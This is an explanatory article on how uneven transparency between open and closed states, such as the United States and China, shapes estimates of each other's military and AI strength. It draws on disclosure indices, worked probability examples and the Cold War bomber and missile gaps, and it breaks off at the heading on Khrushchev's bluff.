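# Uneven transparency between open and closed societies and how rivals estimate each other's AI

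## What does it mean for one rival to be more transparent than another?

Asymmetric transparency means that one of two rival states is much easier to observe than the other. Outsiders can follow its programmes, spending and failures, while the other state keeps most of these out of view. The description fits the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and writers now apply it mostly to the United States and China, which compete in military power and artificial intelligence (AI). To decide how much to spend and how fast to move, each government needs some estimate of what the other has. When only one side publishes its accounts and debates them in public, the two governments base their estimates on very different evidence and may make different kinds of mistakes.

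### Open and closed societies

An open society here means a state whose budgets, legislature and press reveal much about its programmes, and a closed society means one whose government controls most of that information. The difference is one of degree, since no state is completely open or completely closed. As War on the Rocks' *In the Struggle Against Autocracy, Transparency Is a Key Weapon* puts it, "Every government has its secrets, but some need them more than others."

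Since 2010, researchers at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation have scored six states with interests in Northeast Asia on eight kinds of disclosure, including defence budgets, legislative oversight, press freedom and reports to the United Nations. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fang and Reidy (2023), in *Northeast Asia Defense Transparency Index 2021–22*, gave Japan 0.843, the United States 0.708, Russia 0.550, China 0.370 and North Korea 0.020. Transparency also varied by category. China published no new defence white paper (a public statement of military strategy) and no detailed budget in that period, but the United States filed none of its UN reports, for the first time since the index began. In the previous edition, *Northeast Asia Defense Transparency Index 2020-21*, Hulme and Cheung (2021) found Russia's defence budget about as transparent as the American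 one, and the United States, Russia and China similarly open about their military activities abroad.

Measures from outside the defence field also put the United States well ahead of China. In the International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2023*, the United States scored 69 out of 100 for the budget information it publishes, and China scored 20. *Open Budget Survey Mongolia 2025* (2026), which also lists scores for other Asian states, gives China 19 in the next round. The Partnership treats 61 as the minimum for informed public debate. On press freedom, Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026) ranked the United States 64th of 180 countries and territories, down seven places in a year, and China 178th. These measures are not fully independent of Hulme and Cheung's scores, since they drew part of their budget score from the Open Budget index and three quarters of their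 media score from Reporters Without Borders.

Closed governments publish so little partly for domestic reasons. In *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland examined which of 240 economic statistics 125 governments reported to international organisations between 1980 and 2010, treating missing figures as evidence. Democracies reported more. They argue that autocrats withhold figures because citizens who all know the economy is failing can more easily protest together. Autocracies also differ widely in how much they disclose. *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) argues that some leaders release data because the threat of unrest keeps rival members of the elite in line. These findings concern economic statistics, not weapons, but they give foreign analysts reason for caution before reading a gap in the record as a sign of a hidden arsenal or hidden weakness, since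 the government may have withheld the information because of its own public.

### The channels

An observer of the United States can draw on many public sources. The government sends Congress an itemised budget, committees question officials in public hearings, listed companies file accounts with the securities regulator, and reporters write about late and failed projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes most of its findings. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite its 2025 audit of the Pentagon's effort to link sensors and commanders across the armed services and allied forces, using AI to sort the incoming information. The auditors recommended a framework to guide investment and measure progress. A foreign reader of that advice learns that the programme exists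 and that it was struggling to show its progress.

An observer of China, or earlier of the Soviet Union, has less to work from: an official total for defence spending, weapons on parade, leaders' speeches, articles by officers and engineers in technical journals, and notices in which military units invite suppliers to bid. The government stages the parades and chooses the totals. The journals and procurement notices are more useful because their writers are trying to get work done at home, though a foreigner has to find and translate them. Fang and Reidy judged most of the material on China's defence ministry website to be propaganda or of no operational value, and much of it is only in Chinese.

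When a rival's publications don't reveal enough, states turn to unilateral monitoring, observing the rival without its cooperation through satellites, spies, intercepts or public records. According to Marchio's *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, American efforts to improve intelligence between 1947 and 1970 focused overwhelmingly on collecting more information, above all on Soviet strategic weapons, and produced the U-2 spy plane and the CORONA satellite. Disclosure scores measure only what a state chooses to reveal, and a rival may see much more.

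### What an observer estimates, and how the estimate goes wrong

"How strong is the rival?" covers several separate questions.

| What the observer estimates | For a bomber force | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Money for aircraft and bases | State funds, company investment, military contracts |
| Inputs | Factories, engines, trained crews | Advanced chips, electricity, data centres, researchers |
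| Tested capability | Range and payload in trials | Scores on standard tests, results of exercises |
| Deployed capability | Squadrons ready to fly | Systems that firms and military units really use |
| Intentions | How many more to build, and for what war | Whether to seek a lead, parity or commercial gain |

Each row is weak evidence for the next. A state can spend heavily and get little for it, or have an excellent system in the laboratory that no unit in the field has learned to use. Intentions are the hardest to judge, because they concern the future and can change quickly. In *Defense Transparency*, Lindsay (2011) distinguishes misperception, which is being wrong about the present, from miscalculation, which is making plans that fail because the future differs from what the planner expected. He adds that disclosure helps only if the audience believes it, so a signal that is hard to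 fake is more useful than a glossy report. The United States has long responded to China's calls for trust by asking for transparency, which China answers by asking for trust.

Suppose a rival has 200 bombers. An estimate of 600 is too high, and an estimate of 50 is too low. An estimate of "between 50 and 1,000" is correct, but a minister deciding whether to double the air force would learn almost nothing from it. American estimates of the 1950s and 1960s sometimes stated such margins around their numbers, according to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers.

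The error in an estimate is *E* − *T*, where *E* is the estimate and *T* is the true figure. Estimates are biased when their average error, over many estimates, is reliably above or below zero. Secrecy might only scatter estimates more widely around the true figure, with roughly as many too high as too low, so one famous mistake cannot establish a bias.

### Estimates, public beliefs and threat inflation

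The conclusions of a government's analysts are distinct from the beliefs of its public. In the United States, the most formal statement of the analysts' view is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint judgement on a question, with dissents recorded. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes how officials first agree terms of reference that define the issues and divide up the drafting. One or more analysts then write a draft, which senior officials from all the agencies review together, and this can take a long time. The law calls for "alternative views held by elements of the intelligence community" (Congressional Research Service, *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*). Any agency may dissent from any part of an estimate, according to a CIA account of the process. Most NIEs are secret when written, but the government sometimes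 releases the main judgements, as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did on its *National Intelligence Council* page with an estimate of "gray zone" conflict, meaning coercion short of open war. Beijing publishes nothing comparable, so even the record of who believed what is fuller for the United States.

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) covers foreign developments. It does not compare American forces with the rival's, a task officials call net assessment. Measuring a "gap" requires figures for both sides, so someone other than the estimators, such as a general, a senator or a newspaper, has to supply the American figures. The comparison can therefore be wrong even if the estimate is sound.

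Public belief can also outlast the evidence. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union led in missiles. As president, he went ahead with his promised build-up even after officials told him privately that the United States was ahead, according to *High Anxiety*, an essay from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy.

The same essay quotes the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". This definition includes a motive, so anyone who adopts it has partly assumed, before looking at any case, that interested people at home cause the distortion. A broader definition, which leaves the cause open, is that threat inflation is a public or official estimate of a rival's strength that is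 higher than the available evidence supports. Under this definition, an honest analyst can inflate a threat, and an estimate that later proves too high is not inflation if the evidence at the time supported it. Thrall and Cramer's book on the subject compares four competing explanations: domestic politics, realism (the pressures of an insecure world), psychology, and constructivism (the shared ideas through which people see a threat).

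A race perception is a belief that a rival is competing for the same capability and is close enough, or far enough ahead, to require speeding up. It combines a judgement about strength with one about intentions, so an observer could count every chip a rival owns and still be wrong about whether there is a race. Talk of "gaps" is a fair sign of such a belief. RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) lists American worries about gaps with China in hypersonic missiles, microelectronics, AI and cobalt. Its title comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which a general worries that the Soviets may have better mine shafts to shelter in. Some of the modern gaps may be real, but RAND objects that people treat every one as a mortal danger without asking which ones matter.

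### Why AI is harder to count

An observer who finds bombers and missiles can count them, and can sometimes use instruments to learn what is inside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz, who describe this case, find no equivalent for AI, because nobody has a measurement of a model's inner workings that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

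Part of the trouble is that AI has no natural unit to count. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) compare it to electricity, a general-purpose technology with countless civilian uses, and note that people do not agree on what counts as AI. Civilian firms do most of the work, and the same system may serve both a bank and an air force. Weapons can differ only in their software, so a satellite photograph may not show whether a drone is steered by a pilot or chooses its own targets.

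Some parts of AI are visible, though. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places the big computing centres that train advanced models somewhere between missile silos, which are large, fixed and distinctive, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A training centre uses a great deal of power and depends on a few chip suppliers. Satellite images, electricity use, hiring and scientific publications give clues to what goes on there, but they cannot reveal how good the resulting model is or whom it serves. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and newer "reasoning" models gain ability by computing longer over each answer, which requires no new training run that an outsider might notice. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, likewise finds large-scale computing partly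 observable and software hard to observe.

A rival can therefore judge a system's quality only by using it, and whether the rival can do that depends on who releases the system. Many of these papers are also written with treaties in mind. Checking a treaty is harder than estimating strength, because an inspector has to rule out cheating, while an analyst needs only a range narrow enough to act on. American analysts could seldom examine a Soviet missile, but anyone can download and test an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its trained parameters.

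### The question and its main answers

For uneven openness to produce race perceptions through biased estimates, it must bias each side's estimate of the other in a predictable direction, and that bias must lead them to believe they are in a race. Biased estimates might not affect policy, because leaders distrust them or have already made up their minds. A race perception might also rest on an accurate estimate of a rival who really is close behind. Testing the first link requires estimates that each side made of the other and a later, better count to compare them with. This is why the Cold War, whose archives have been opened, matters so much in a dispute about AI.

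One view is that secrecy on one side and publicity on the other skew what each rival believes, most often by making the closed rival look stronger than it is. Another view is that the distortion starts at home. The Cato Institute blames contractors, agencies, politicians and news media, and *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a long bipartisan habit of persuading Americans through fear, lately of China. A third view is that the effect depends on what the observer can see, so openness may matter little for things that can be counted in satellite images and a great deal for software, plans and the skill of the people using them.

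## Why might uneven openness distort an estimate?

Secrecy on one side and publicity on the other can distort the two governments' estimates in different ways. Analysts in an open state may assume that the hidden part of a closed rival's programme contains everything the rival could build, and then compare that total with their own state's budget. They also read about their own side's failures but not the rival's, and hear boasts that nobody inside the closed state can contradict. Officials in the closed state see so many conflicting public statements that they may not know which ones are policy, and they may suspect that the open state publishes documents to deceive them.

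In principle, a careful analyst can correct for all of these errors. Some scholars also argue that openness calms a rivalry, and a well-known argument in economics implies that a rival's silence is a sign of weakness.

### Worst cases and mismatched comparisons

Analysts who cannot see inside a rival's factories still have to give ministers a number. They can often estimate the most the rival could build from its floor space, metal supplies and trained workers, without knowing its plans. If they report that maximum, they assume the hidden part of the programme is as large as it could be, so the figure is almost always too high as a forecast. Analysts may instead assume that the rival thinks and behaves as their own side does, and so has similar plans. This is called mirror-imaging, and it can make the estimate too high or too low.

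An invented example shows how much the choice between a worst-case and a mean estimate matters. Suppose that an open state expects to field 70 missiles in five years. Its analysts think there is a 20% chance that its closed rival is running a crash programme that would produce 200 missiles, and an 80% chance that it is running a modest one that would produce 20. The worst case is 200 missiles, and the mean is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 20 = 56. From the same evidence, a newspaper using the worst case could report that the open state will be 130 missiles behind, while one using the mean could report that it will be 14 ahead.

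The gap of 130 also comes from comparing two different kinds of figure. The 70 is the open state's programmed force, which is what it has budgeted to build, while the 200 is the rival's possible force, which is what it could build at full effort. If the open state could build 250 at full effort, comparing the two possible forces would put it 50 ahead.

| Comparison (invented figures) | Open state | Closed rival | Result |
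|---|---|---|---|
| Open state's budget, rival's full effort | 70 | 200 | Gap of 130 |
| Open state's budget, mean estimate of rival | 70 | 56 | Lead of 14 |
| Open state's budget, rival's most likely programme | 70 | 20 | Lead of 50 |
| Full effort on both sides | 250 | 200 | Lead of 50 |

A gap appears only when analysts compare one state's budget with what its rival could build at full effort. Uneven openness makes this mistake easy, because the open state's budget is public and precise, while the rival's is missing and its capacity is one of the few things outsiders can calculate. Analysts in the closed state can read the open state's planned force in its budget, so they have less reason to rely on estimates of what it could build.

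Preparing for the worst case can still be sensible. Suppose the open state wants to match its rival, and being one missile short is *k* times as bad as having one to spare. The odds against a crash programme are 4 to 1, so building 200 is the better policy whenever *k* is greater than 4. A government that thinks a shortfall would be disastrous can therefore build 200 missiles while believing that the rival will probably have 20. The estimate is distorted only when someone presents the 200 as what the rival has.

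New evidence should change the estimate, even when a search finds nothing. Suppose spy planes photograph part of the rival's territory and see no missiles. The search had a 50% chance of missing a crash programme and a 90% chance of missing a modest one, which would have fewer sites to find. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the analysts multiply the odds of a crash programme by the ratio of those two chances:

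1/4 × 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.14

Odds of 0.14 to 1 are a probability of about 12%, down from 20%. The mean falls from 56 to about 42. If a second, independent search of the same quality also found nothing, the probability would fall to about 7% and the mean to about 33. The worst case would still be 200, because neither search could rule out a crash programme, so an analyst who reports only the worst case will keep reporting 200 until someone proves it impossible.

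The result depends on how well the rival hides each programme. If the search was equally likely to miss either one, finding nothing should not change the estimate. If the search had a 90% chance of missing a closely guarded crash programme but only a 50% chance of missing a modest one, finding nothing should raise the probability of a crash programme to about 31% and the mean to about 76. Two analysts can therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions after seeing the same empty photographs, without either reasoning badly.

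### Published failures and cheap bluffs

Suppose, again with invented figures, that two rivals each test ten missiles and each has five failures. The open state's auditors and reporters describe all ten of its tests. The closed state releases film of only its five successes. Anyone who counts the published results will conclude that the open state's missiles work half the time and the closed state's work every time. This mainly misleads the open state, because the closed state's analysts can find out about the failures on both sides.

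Analysts can correct for uneven openness by remembering that a closed state would have hidden its failures, but people often don't do this well enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players receiving the information were not sceptical enough about what the others withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Intelligence analysts seldom get such feedback, since they may wait decades to learn what a rival had. The experiment used a simple game without trained analysts, so it shows that the error is natural but not how large it is inside a government.

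A closed state can also bluff more easily. If an American general exaggerates the performance of a new weapon, auditors, members of Congress and reporters may contradict the claim. A general in a closed state runs much less risk of that. The political scientist David Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, describes the usual theory of why states bluff, which is that a weak state may get better terms by pretending to be strong than by admitting its weakness. Because weak and strong states would both claim to be strong, a listener can't tell them apart from the claim alone.

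Lindsey's example is the siege of Munfordville, Kentucky, in September 1862, during the American Civil War. Confederate officers repeatedly demanded that the Union garrison surrender. Its commander, John Wilder, had already beaten off one attack and assumed they were bluffing, but by then a Confederate army of about 24,000 had arrived. A Confederate general let Wilder ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle.

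If everyone were as sceptical as Wilder, easy bluffing would make a closed state's claims uninformative, but it would not make the state look stronger. Bluffing inflates estimates only when listeners discount the claims too little, as many players in the laboratory game did. A closed state may also want to look weaker or friendlier than it is. In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) distinguishes a state that wants concessions, which has reason to exaggerate how much it cares and how ready it is to fight, from a rising state with hostile aims. The rising state has reason to pretend that its aims are compatible with its rival's, to avoid opposition until it is stronger. Secrecy makes both lies easier, so an observer cannot know which way to correct its estimate without some idea of what the closed state wants.

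### Too many voices

Legislators, generals, officials and newspapers in an open society constantly contradict one another in public, and this noise makes its real policy hard to pick out. An observer in a closed state may have far more information about the open state than the open state has about the closed one, and still misjudge what the open state will do.

The best-known study of this problem, "The Surprising Logic of Transparency" (1999) by Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, weighs two opposed ideas about openness. One is that a government that can watch its opponent's debates will see that the opponent does not want war, and will be harder to surprise. The other is that it will see so much that it can find support for whatever it already believes. According to *Too Much Information*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article, Finel and Lord examined seven crises, from the War of 1812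 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, but four ended in war. Openness often made the crisis worse, though its effect was unclear in the First World War. In one case, a lack of openness seems to have let tensions ease.

In the crisis that led to the 1967 war, Egypt was closed and Israel was open. The Israeli press gave most space to Israeli leaders' belligerent statements, but also reported that the public was divided about how to respond. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, concluded from the divisions that he could safely draw out the crisis for political gain. Finel and Lord describe him as "overwhelmed by the 'noise' of Israeli domestic politics". In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, Britain and France, which both had free presses, came close to war over territory in the Upper Nile Valley. Newspapers in each country emphasized hostile remarks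 over conciliatory ones. The main policymakers kept communicating secretly, and the crisis ended when France accepted a humiliating defeat.

Of these two crises, only the one in 1967 is an example of uneven openness. Finel and Lord looked only at disputes that had already become crises. If openness prevents many disputes from getting that far, their study would miss the main benefit of openness.

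The errors ran in both directions. Newspapers made Britain and France look more warlike to each other than they were. In *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?*, Lord describes an open state that looked weaker than it was. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein saw that Congress and the American public gave only weak support to President George H. W. Bush's threat to drive Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, and he boasted that the United States did not have "the stomach" for a costly war. Noise alone therefore seems to scatter estimates of an open state's intentions more than it biases them.

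Human psychology may bias the estimate. *Lost in Transmission* (Casler and Jost, 2025) reviews evidence that people faced with mixed signals tend to give too much weight to those that support the worst case or their existing beliefs. They often take inconsistency for deceit when it is only disorganisation. They also tend to overestimate how centralised other governments are, so they may take one official's remark as state policy. An open society, where many people are free to speak, gives a suspicious observer many such remarks to choose from.

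Casler and Jost's own argument concerns a different source of noise. Following Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, they define noise as a change in a message's meaning between the leader who intends it and the foreign leader who receives it. Officials may change a message because they misunderstand what their leader wants or disagree with it. Regular meetings, clear instructions and a competent staff reduce both problems. Casler and Jost call governments with such routines "open" and governments without them "closed", but these terms describe how leaders work with their officials, not how free the press is.

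Casler and Jost tested the argument on India, which reformed its routines in the mid-1960s, using archives from six countries. In 1962 the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was also foreign minister. Diplomats and military chiefs sat on separate committees, and Nehru kept border disputes away from the defence committee. At talks in Geneva that year, Indian officials had no clear guidance and did not sign a joint communiqué. Chinese leaders misread Nehru's intentions, and Casler and Jost argue that this helped cause the war between the two countries. After the 1965 war with Pakistan, the next prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, worked through a regular cabinet committee with separate foreign and defence ministers. Pakistani leaders understood Shastri's messages correctly, which helped the two sides reach a settlement at Tashkent in 1966.

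India was a democracy in both cases, so democracy alone cannot explain why one set of messages was clear and the other was not. Casler and Jost point out that China's institutions should have made it better than Pakistan at understanding India's messages. However, the two cases come from different stages of a conflict, one before a war and the other at the end of a war.

Closed societies also produce this kind of noise. After a North Korean submarine sank a South Korean warship in 2010, China's foreign ministry and its military issued contradictory statements because the leadership had given them unclear guidance. The main difference is that in an open society, many unofficial voices add to any confusion among officials.

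### Distrust of public information

An official in a state that controls its newspapers may assume that other governments control theirs. The official could dismiss a published American budget as propaganda, or read a report of a failed weapon test as a trick to make rivals relax. Ignoring an open state's admissions of weakness would raise the official's estimate of its strength, while ignoring its boasts would lower it. Suspicion is more clearly harmful when the published information concerns intentions, because the official would then discount statements that the open state does not want a conflict.

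Some experimental evidence suggests that people trust secrets more than public information. *The Secrecy Heuristic*, a paper in the journal *Political Psychology*, reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In one, people who made recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret than to public information. In another, people judged documents attributed to the State Department and the National Security Council to be of higher quality when the documents were secret. The researchers concluded in The New York Times that people inflate the value of secret information "simply because it is secret".

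These experiments did not involve officials of a closed state, so they support the idea only indirectly. They also suggest that the same habit affects open states. A Chinese analyst might trust a stolen memo over a public budget, and an American analyst might trust an intercepted conversation over a Chinese engineering journal, even if the public source is better.

### The case that openness reassures

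Several scholars think that openness usually makes rivals less afraid of each other. Bell's *What you don't know can hurt you* (2013), a statistical study of the years 1982 to 1999, measured how much access each state gave to foreign journalists and found that states giving more access were less likely to start conflicts. This is some evidence against a simple reading of Finel and Lord, and it covers many more cases. But it does not show that outsiders estimated the open states accurately. Peaceful states may be more willing to let journalists in. Lord also notes that transparency may be an effect of peace rather than its cause, although she thinks transparency is good for international politics on balance.

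Yoder and Spaniel (2022), in *Costly Concealment*, explain how openness could reassure a rival. Planning and carrying out a hostile policy requires many people and organisations to communicate, and outsiders may notice. A government can reduce that risk by watching its own officials and restricting what they tell one another, but this makes its policies less effective. A hostile government in an open society therefore has to give up much of that effectiveness to appear friendly. When foreigners see no sign of hostility there, they have good reason to believe there is none. Yoder and Spaniel develop this argument in a formal model and illustrate it with Germany's attempts to reassure other powers in July 1914.

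As in the missile example, finding nothing is informative to the extent that the search would have found something. Uneven openness therefore reassures only one side. The closed state can take comfort from the absence of leaked war plans in the open state, but the open state can take little comfort from the same absence in the closed state, where leaks are rare in any case. On this account, the open state should be the more frightened of the two. The closed state will be reassured, however, only if its officials believe that secrets are hard to keep in an open society. If they think the government controls the open state's press, the absence of leaks will not reassure them.

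Openness about weapons can also have a different effect from openness about intentions, and an accurate estimate is not always calming. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, quotes Lord's warning in a later book that information about military capabilities "may show vulnerability and encourage aggression by the strong against the weak".

### Silence as a sign of weakness

If analysts usually fill a rival's silence with the worst case, economic theory suggests they should infer the opposite. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has several pieces of information about a product and may conceal any of them but may not lie. The buyer knows this and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman published a related paper on warranties and product quality in the same year.

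This example of the argument again uses invented numbers. Suppose a closed state has 20, 50, 100, 150 or 200 missiles, and each number is equally likely. If it would stay silent whatever the number, observers will expect the average, 104. A state with 150 or 200 would then show its missiles to look stronger. Observers now know that a silent state has 20, 50 or 100, with an average of about 57. A state with 100 therefore shows its missiles as well, and the average for a silent state drops to 35. A state with 50 then does the same, and only a state with 20 has nothing to gain by showing its missiles. Observers can then conclude that any silent state has 20. If this argument held for real states, a closed government's secrecy would be good evidence that it was weak.

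The argument depends on conditions that rivals often do not meet. Milgrom assumes that communication costs nothing, that the salesman cannot misreport, and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. A buyer knows that a used car has a mileage and can notice that the salesman has not mentioned it, but a foreign analyst may not know that a programme exists. Films of a missile test can be misleading, so a strong state may have no quick way to prove its strength. Governments also keep secrets from their own citizens, as the research on economic statistics shows, and they may do this whether weak or strong.

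Lindsey's main point is that secrecy can also be useful in war. In Lindsey's model, one state can attack directly or indirectly, and its opponent has to choose which attack to guard against. Guarding against the right one lowers the attacker's chance of winning. Both sides know how well the direct attack would work, but only the attacker knows how well the indirect one would.

Suppose an unguarded direct attack succeeds 40% of the time, while an unguarded indirect attack succeeds 20% of the time for a weak attacker and 80% for a strong one. Guarding against the right attack halves its chance of success. If a weak attacker reveals its position, the opponent guards against the direct attack and the attacker's chance is 20%. If it hides its position and the opponent guards against the wrong attack, its chance is 40%. A strong attacker that reveals its position has a 40% chance, because the opponent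 guards against the indirect attack. If it hides its position and the opponent guesses wrong, its chance is 80%.

Both attackers can therefore double their chances by keeping quiet, if the opponent guesses wrongly. A strong state would still negotiate a better deal by revealing its strength. But when the military gain from surprise is larger than the diplomatic gain from disclosure, strong and weak states both stay silent, even if they could prove their strength at no cost. Rivals then can't infer anything about a state's strength from its silence. They can't infer much from its willingness to fight either, because in Lindsey's model both strong and weak states sometimes fight.

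A closed state can benefit when its rival overestimates it, because the rival may spend its resources on the wrong defences. In 1943 the Allies persuaded Germany that they had a large army in the eastern Mediterranean ready to invade Greece. The army did not exist, but Germany moved forces away from Sicily, where the Allies were about to land.

Yoder adds that a rising state may hide its strength even in peacetime, because rivals who knew how strong it was becoming might act to stop it. Milgrom's salesman, by contrast, always wants the product to look as good as possible. Yoder also argues that friendly states struggle to prove they are friendly, since the most convincing gestures, such as giving up weapons, would leave them exposed. When a rising rival says little about its forces, an observer cannot easily tell whether it is weak, biding its time, or friendly but unwilling to expose itself.

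## How did the United States come to see bomber and missile gaps that did not exist?

Twice between 1954 and 1961, American officials forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have many more long-range weapons than the United States, first bombers and then missiles. Both forecasts were far too high. They are unusually good cases for testing whether uneven openness distorts estimates, because the CIA has released the forecasts, the dissents, much of the evidence, and its later counts of actual Soviet forces.

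### The bomber gap

In April 1954, American air attachés in Moscow watched Soviet crews rehearse for the May Day air show. They saw between 12 and 20 of a new long-range jet bomber that American officials called the Bison, and Air Force analysts guessed that the Soviet Union had built 25 to 40. On 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day, the attachés saw ten Bisons fly past, then nine, then nine more. The analysts again assumed that about half the fleet had flown, which put the total at roughly 56. In many retellings, some of the same aircraft circled out of sight and flew past twice. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan reports only that some analysts later suspected this trick and that no one has confirmed it.

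The display mattered because it seemed to confirm a calculation of Soviet bomber production. The Fili plant in Moscow built all the Bisons. Foreigners could not go in, but they could watch the new aircraft take off, and German reconnaissance photographs from the Second World War showed the size of the buildings. Air Force analysts worked out the most efficient use of the floor space and assumed two shifts of workers, output that rose with practice as in American aircraft factories, and a second plant within a few years. On these assumptions, the Soviet Union could have about 500 long-range bombers by the early 1960s. The intelligence agencies adopted that figure in their 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, and the Air Force at one point expected 600 to 800 Bisons.

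Kaplan argues that the calculation also depended on an assumption about Soviet goals. American studies suggested that an attacker would need about 500 such bombers to destroy the targets inside the United States, and analysts took it for granted that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to do so. The factory's capacity and this assumed goal seemed to support each other, so the analysts reported a possible force as the likely one, although no one had seen a Soviet production plan.

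By the spring of 1956 the argument was public, and *U.S. News and World Report* asked whether the United States was losing in the air. Americans heard that the Soviet Union already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s, the new American heavy bomber, and would stay ahead for some time "if they keep on the production curve we are now predicting". The Air Force pressed for faster B-52 production and eventually bought almost 750, along with more than 2,000 shorter-range B-47s, many of them ordered before the scare.

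CIA economists under Edward Proctor found the mistake by reading the numbers on the bombers' tails. The Air Force had assumed that the Fili plant built Bisons in batches of ten. In the attachés' photographs, the numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, and never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. Other markings showed when the plant had made each aircraft. It took about as long to get from number 22 to 24 as from 24 to 31, so it would hardly have had time to build numbers 25 to 30. The economists concluded that the plant worked in batches of five, so the Soviet Union was producing about half as many Bisons as the agencies had forecast. Air Force analysts replied that the sample was small and that the CIA was relying on an absence of evidence.

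### Did the U-2 feed the bomber gap or end it?

Accounts disagree about how U-2 spy plane flights affected the bomber scare. In one version, a pilot photographed about 30 Bison bombers at an airfield near Leningrad on 9 July 1956, and analysts multiplied that figure by the number of Soviet bomber bases. Those aircraft were the whole fleet, so on this account the flights made the scare worse.

The CIA's once-secret history of the U-2 (1992) contradicts this story. The two flights of 9 July covered Eastern Europe, Ukraine and Belorussia, and the flight to Leningrad was on 4 July. Photographs from the July flights showed no Bisons at nine long-range bomber bases, although the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. Because of the photographs, the White House turned down Air Force requests for extra B-52s, and in November 1956 the CIA began issuing new figures for Bison production.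 The agency's historians had some reason to flatter its own aircraft, but the refused requests and revised figures are specific acts that do not fit the other version. The large forecasts also rested on the Fili plant and the 1955 display, so they can be explained without a U-2 photograph.

The CIA's claim that the photographs wrote "finis" to the controversy is too strong. As the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out, the Soviet Union could still have been producing Bisons even though none were found at those bases. Security rules also kept the photographs from many of the analysts who wrote the estimates. In Kaplan's account, the Air Force and the CIA's economists were still deadlocked in 1957, and in April 1958 Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimates, was still advising that the bomber figures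 should come down. The 1956 flights persuaded the few people who saw the results, but the official forecast came down more than a year later.

### From Sputnik to the missile gap

On 26 August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October, and a second satellite, carrying a dog, a month later. These achievements were real, and the United States had not yet matched them.

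Sputnik also ended the dispute over bombers. The agencies could drop their forecast of a large bomber fleet and still believe that Moscow wanted a large force aimed at the United States, because it might now be building that force out of missiles. In November 1957 they projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. They had no hard evidence for this number, since the Soviet Union had only just begun testing ICBMs. Kaplan argues that the Air Force had in effect kept the number 500 and changed the word "bombers" to "ICBMs". Much of this history comes from interviews, so the reasoning behind the switch is harder to establish than the figures.

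In the same month, a committee delivered a secret report on the country's defences. President Dwight Eisenhower had asked it for a second opinion on early warning of an attack and the protection of civilians. The Gaither report, named after the committee's first chairman, warned that the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, were vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. Its contents soon leaked, and a newspaper headline announced, "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". The committee could not have known how little evidence supported the missile forecasts.

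The United States had scheduled 24 Atlas missiles for 1960 and 65 for 1961. Bird and Bird say the gap came from comparing these planned figures with erroneous estimates of future Soviet strength. In February 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many operational ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. He added that the gap would be temporary, because the United States was concentrating on more advanced missiles, but newspapers led with the three-to-one ratio.

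Failed launches also made the American side look weak. The United States tested its rockets in public, and Bird and Bird write that well-known failures, and the pessimism they caused, hid the success of several American missiles. The first attempt to launch the new Titan missile failed in December 1958. The Soviet Union could hide much worse failures. On 24 October 1960, a new type of missile exploded at the Tyuratam test range in Kazakhstan. Clandestine sources later told the CIA that the explosion had killed or injured hundreds of people. Moscow Radio reported that the commander of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, had died in an air crash, and the Soviet press never mentioned the explosion. American analysts knew almost at once that something odd had happened at the range, but took months to work out what.

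### Khrushchev's bluff

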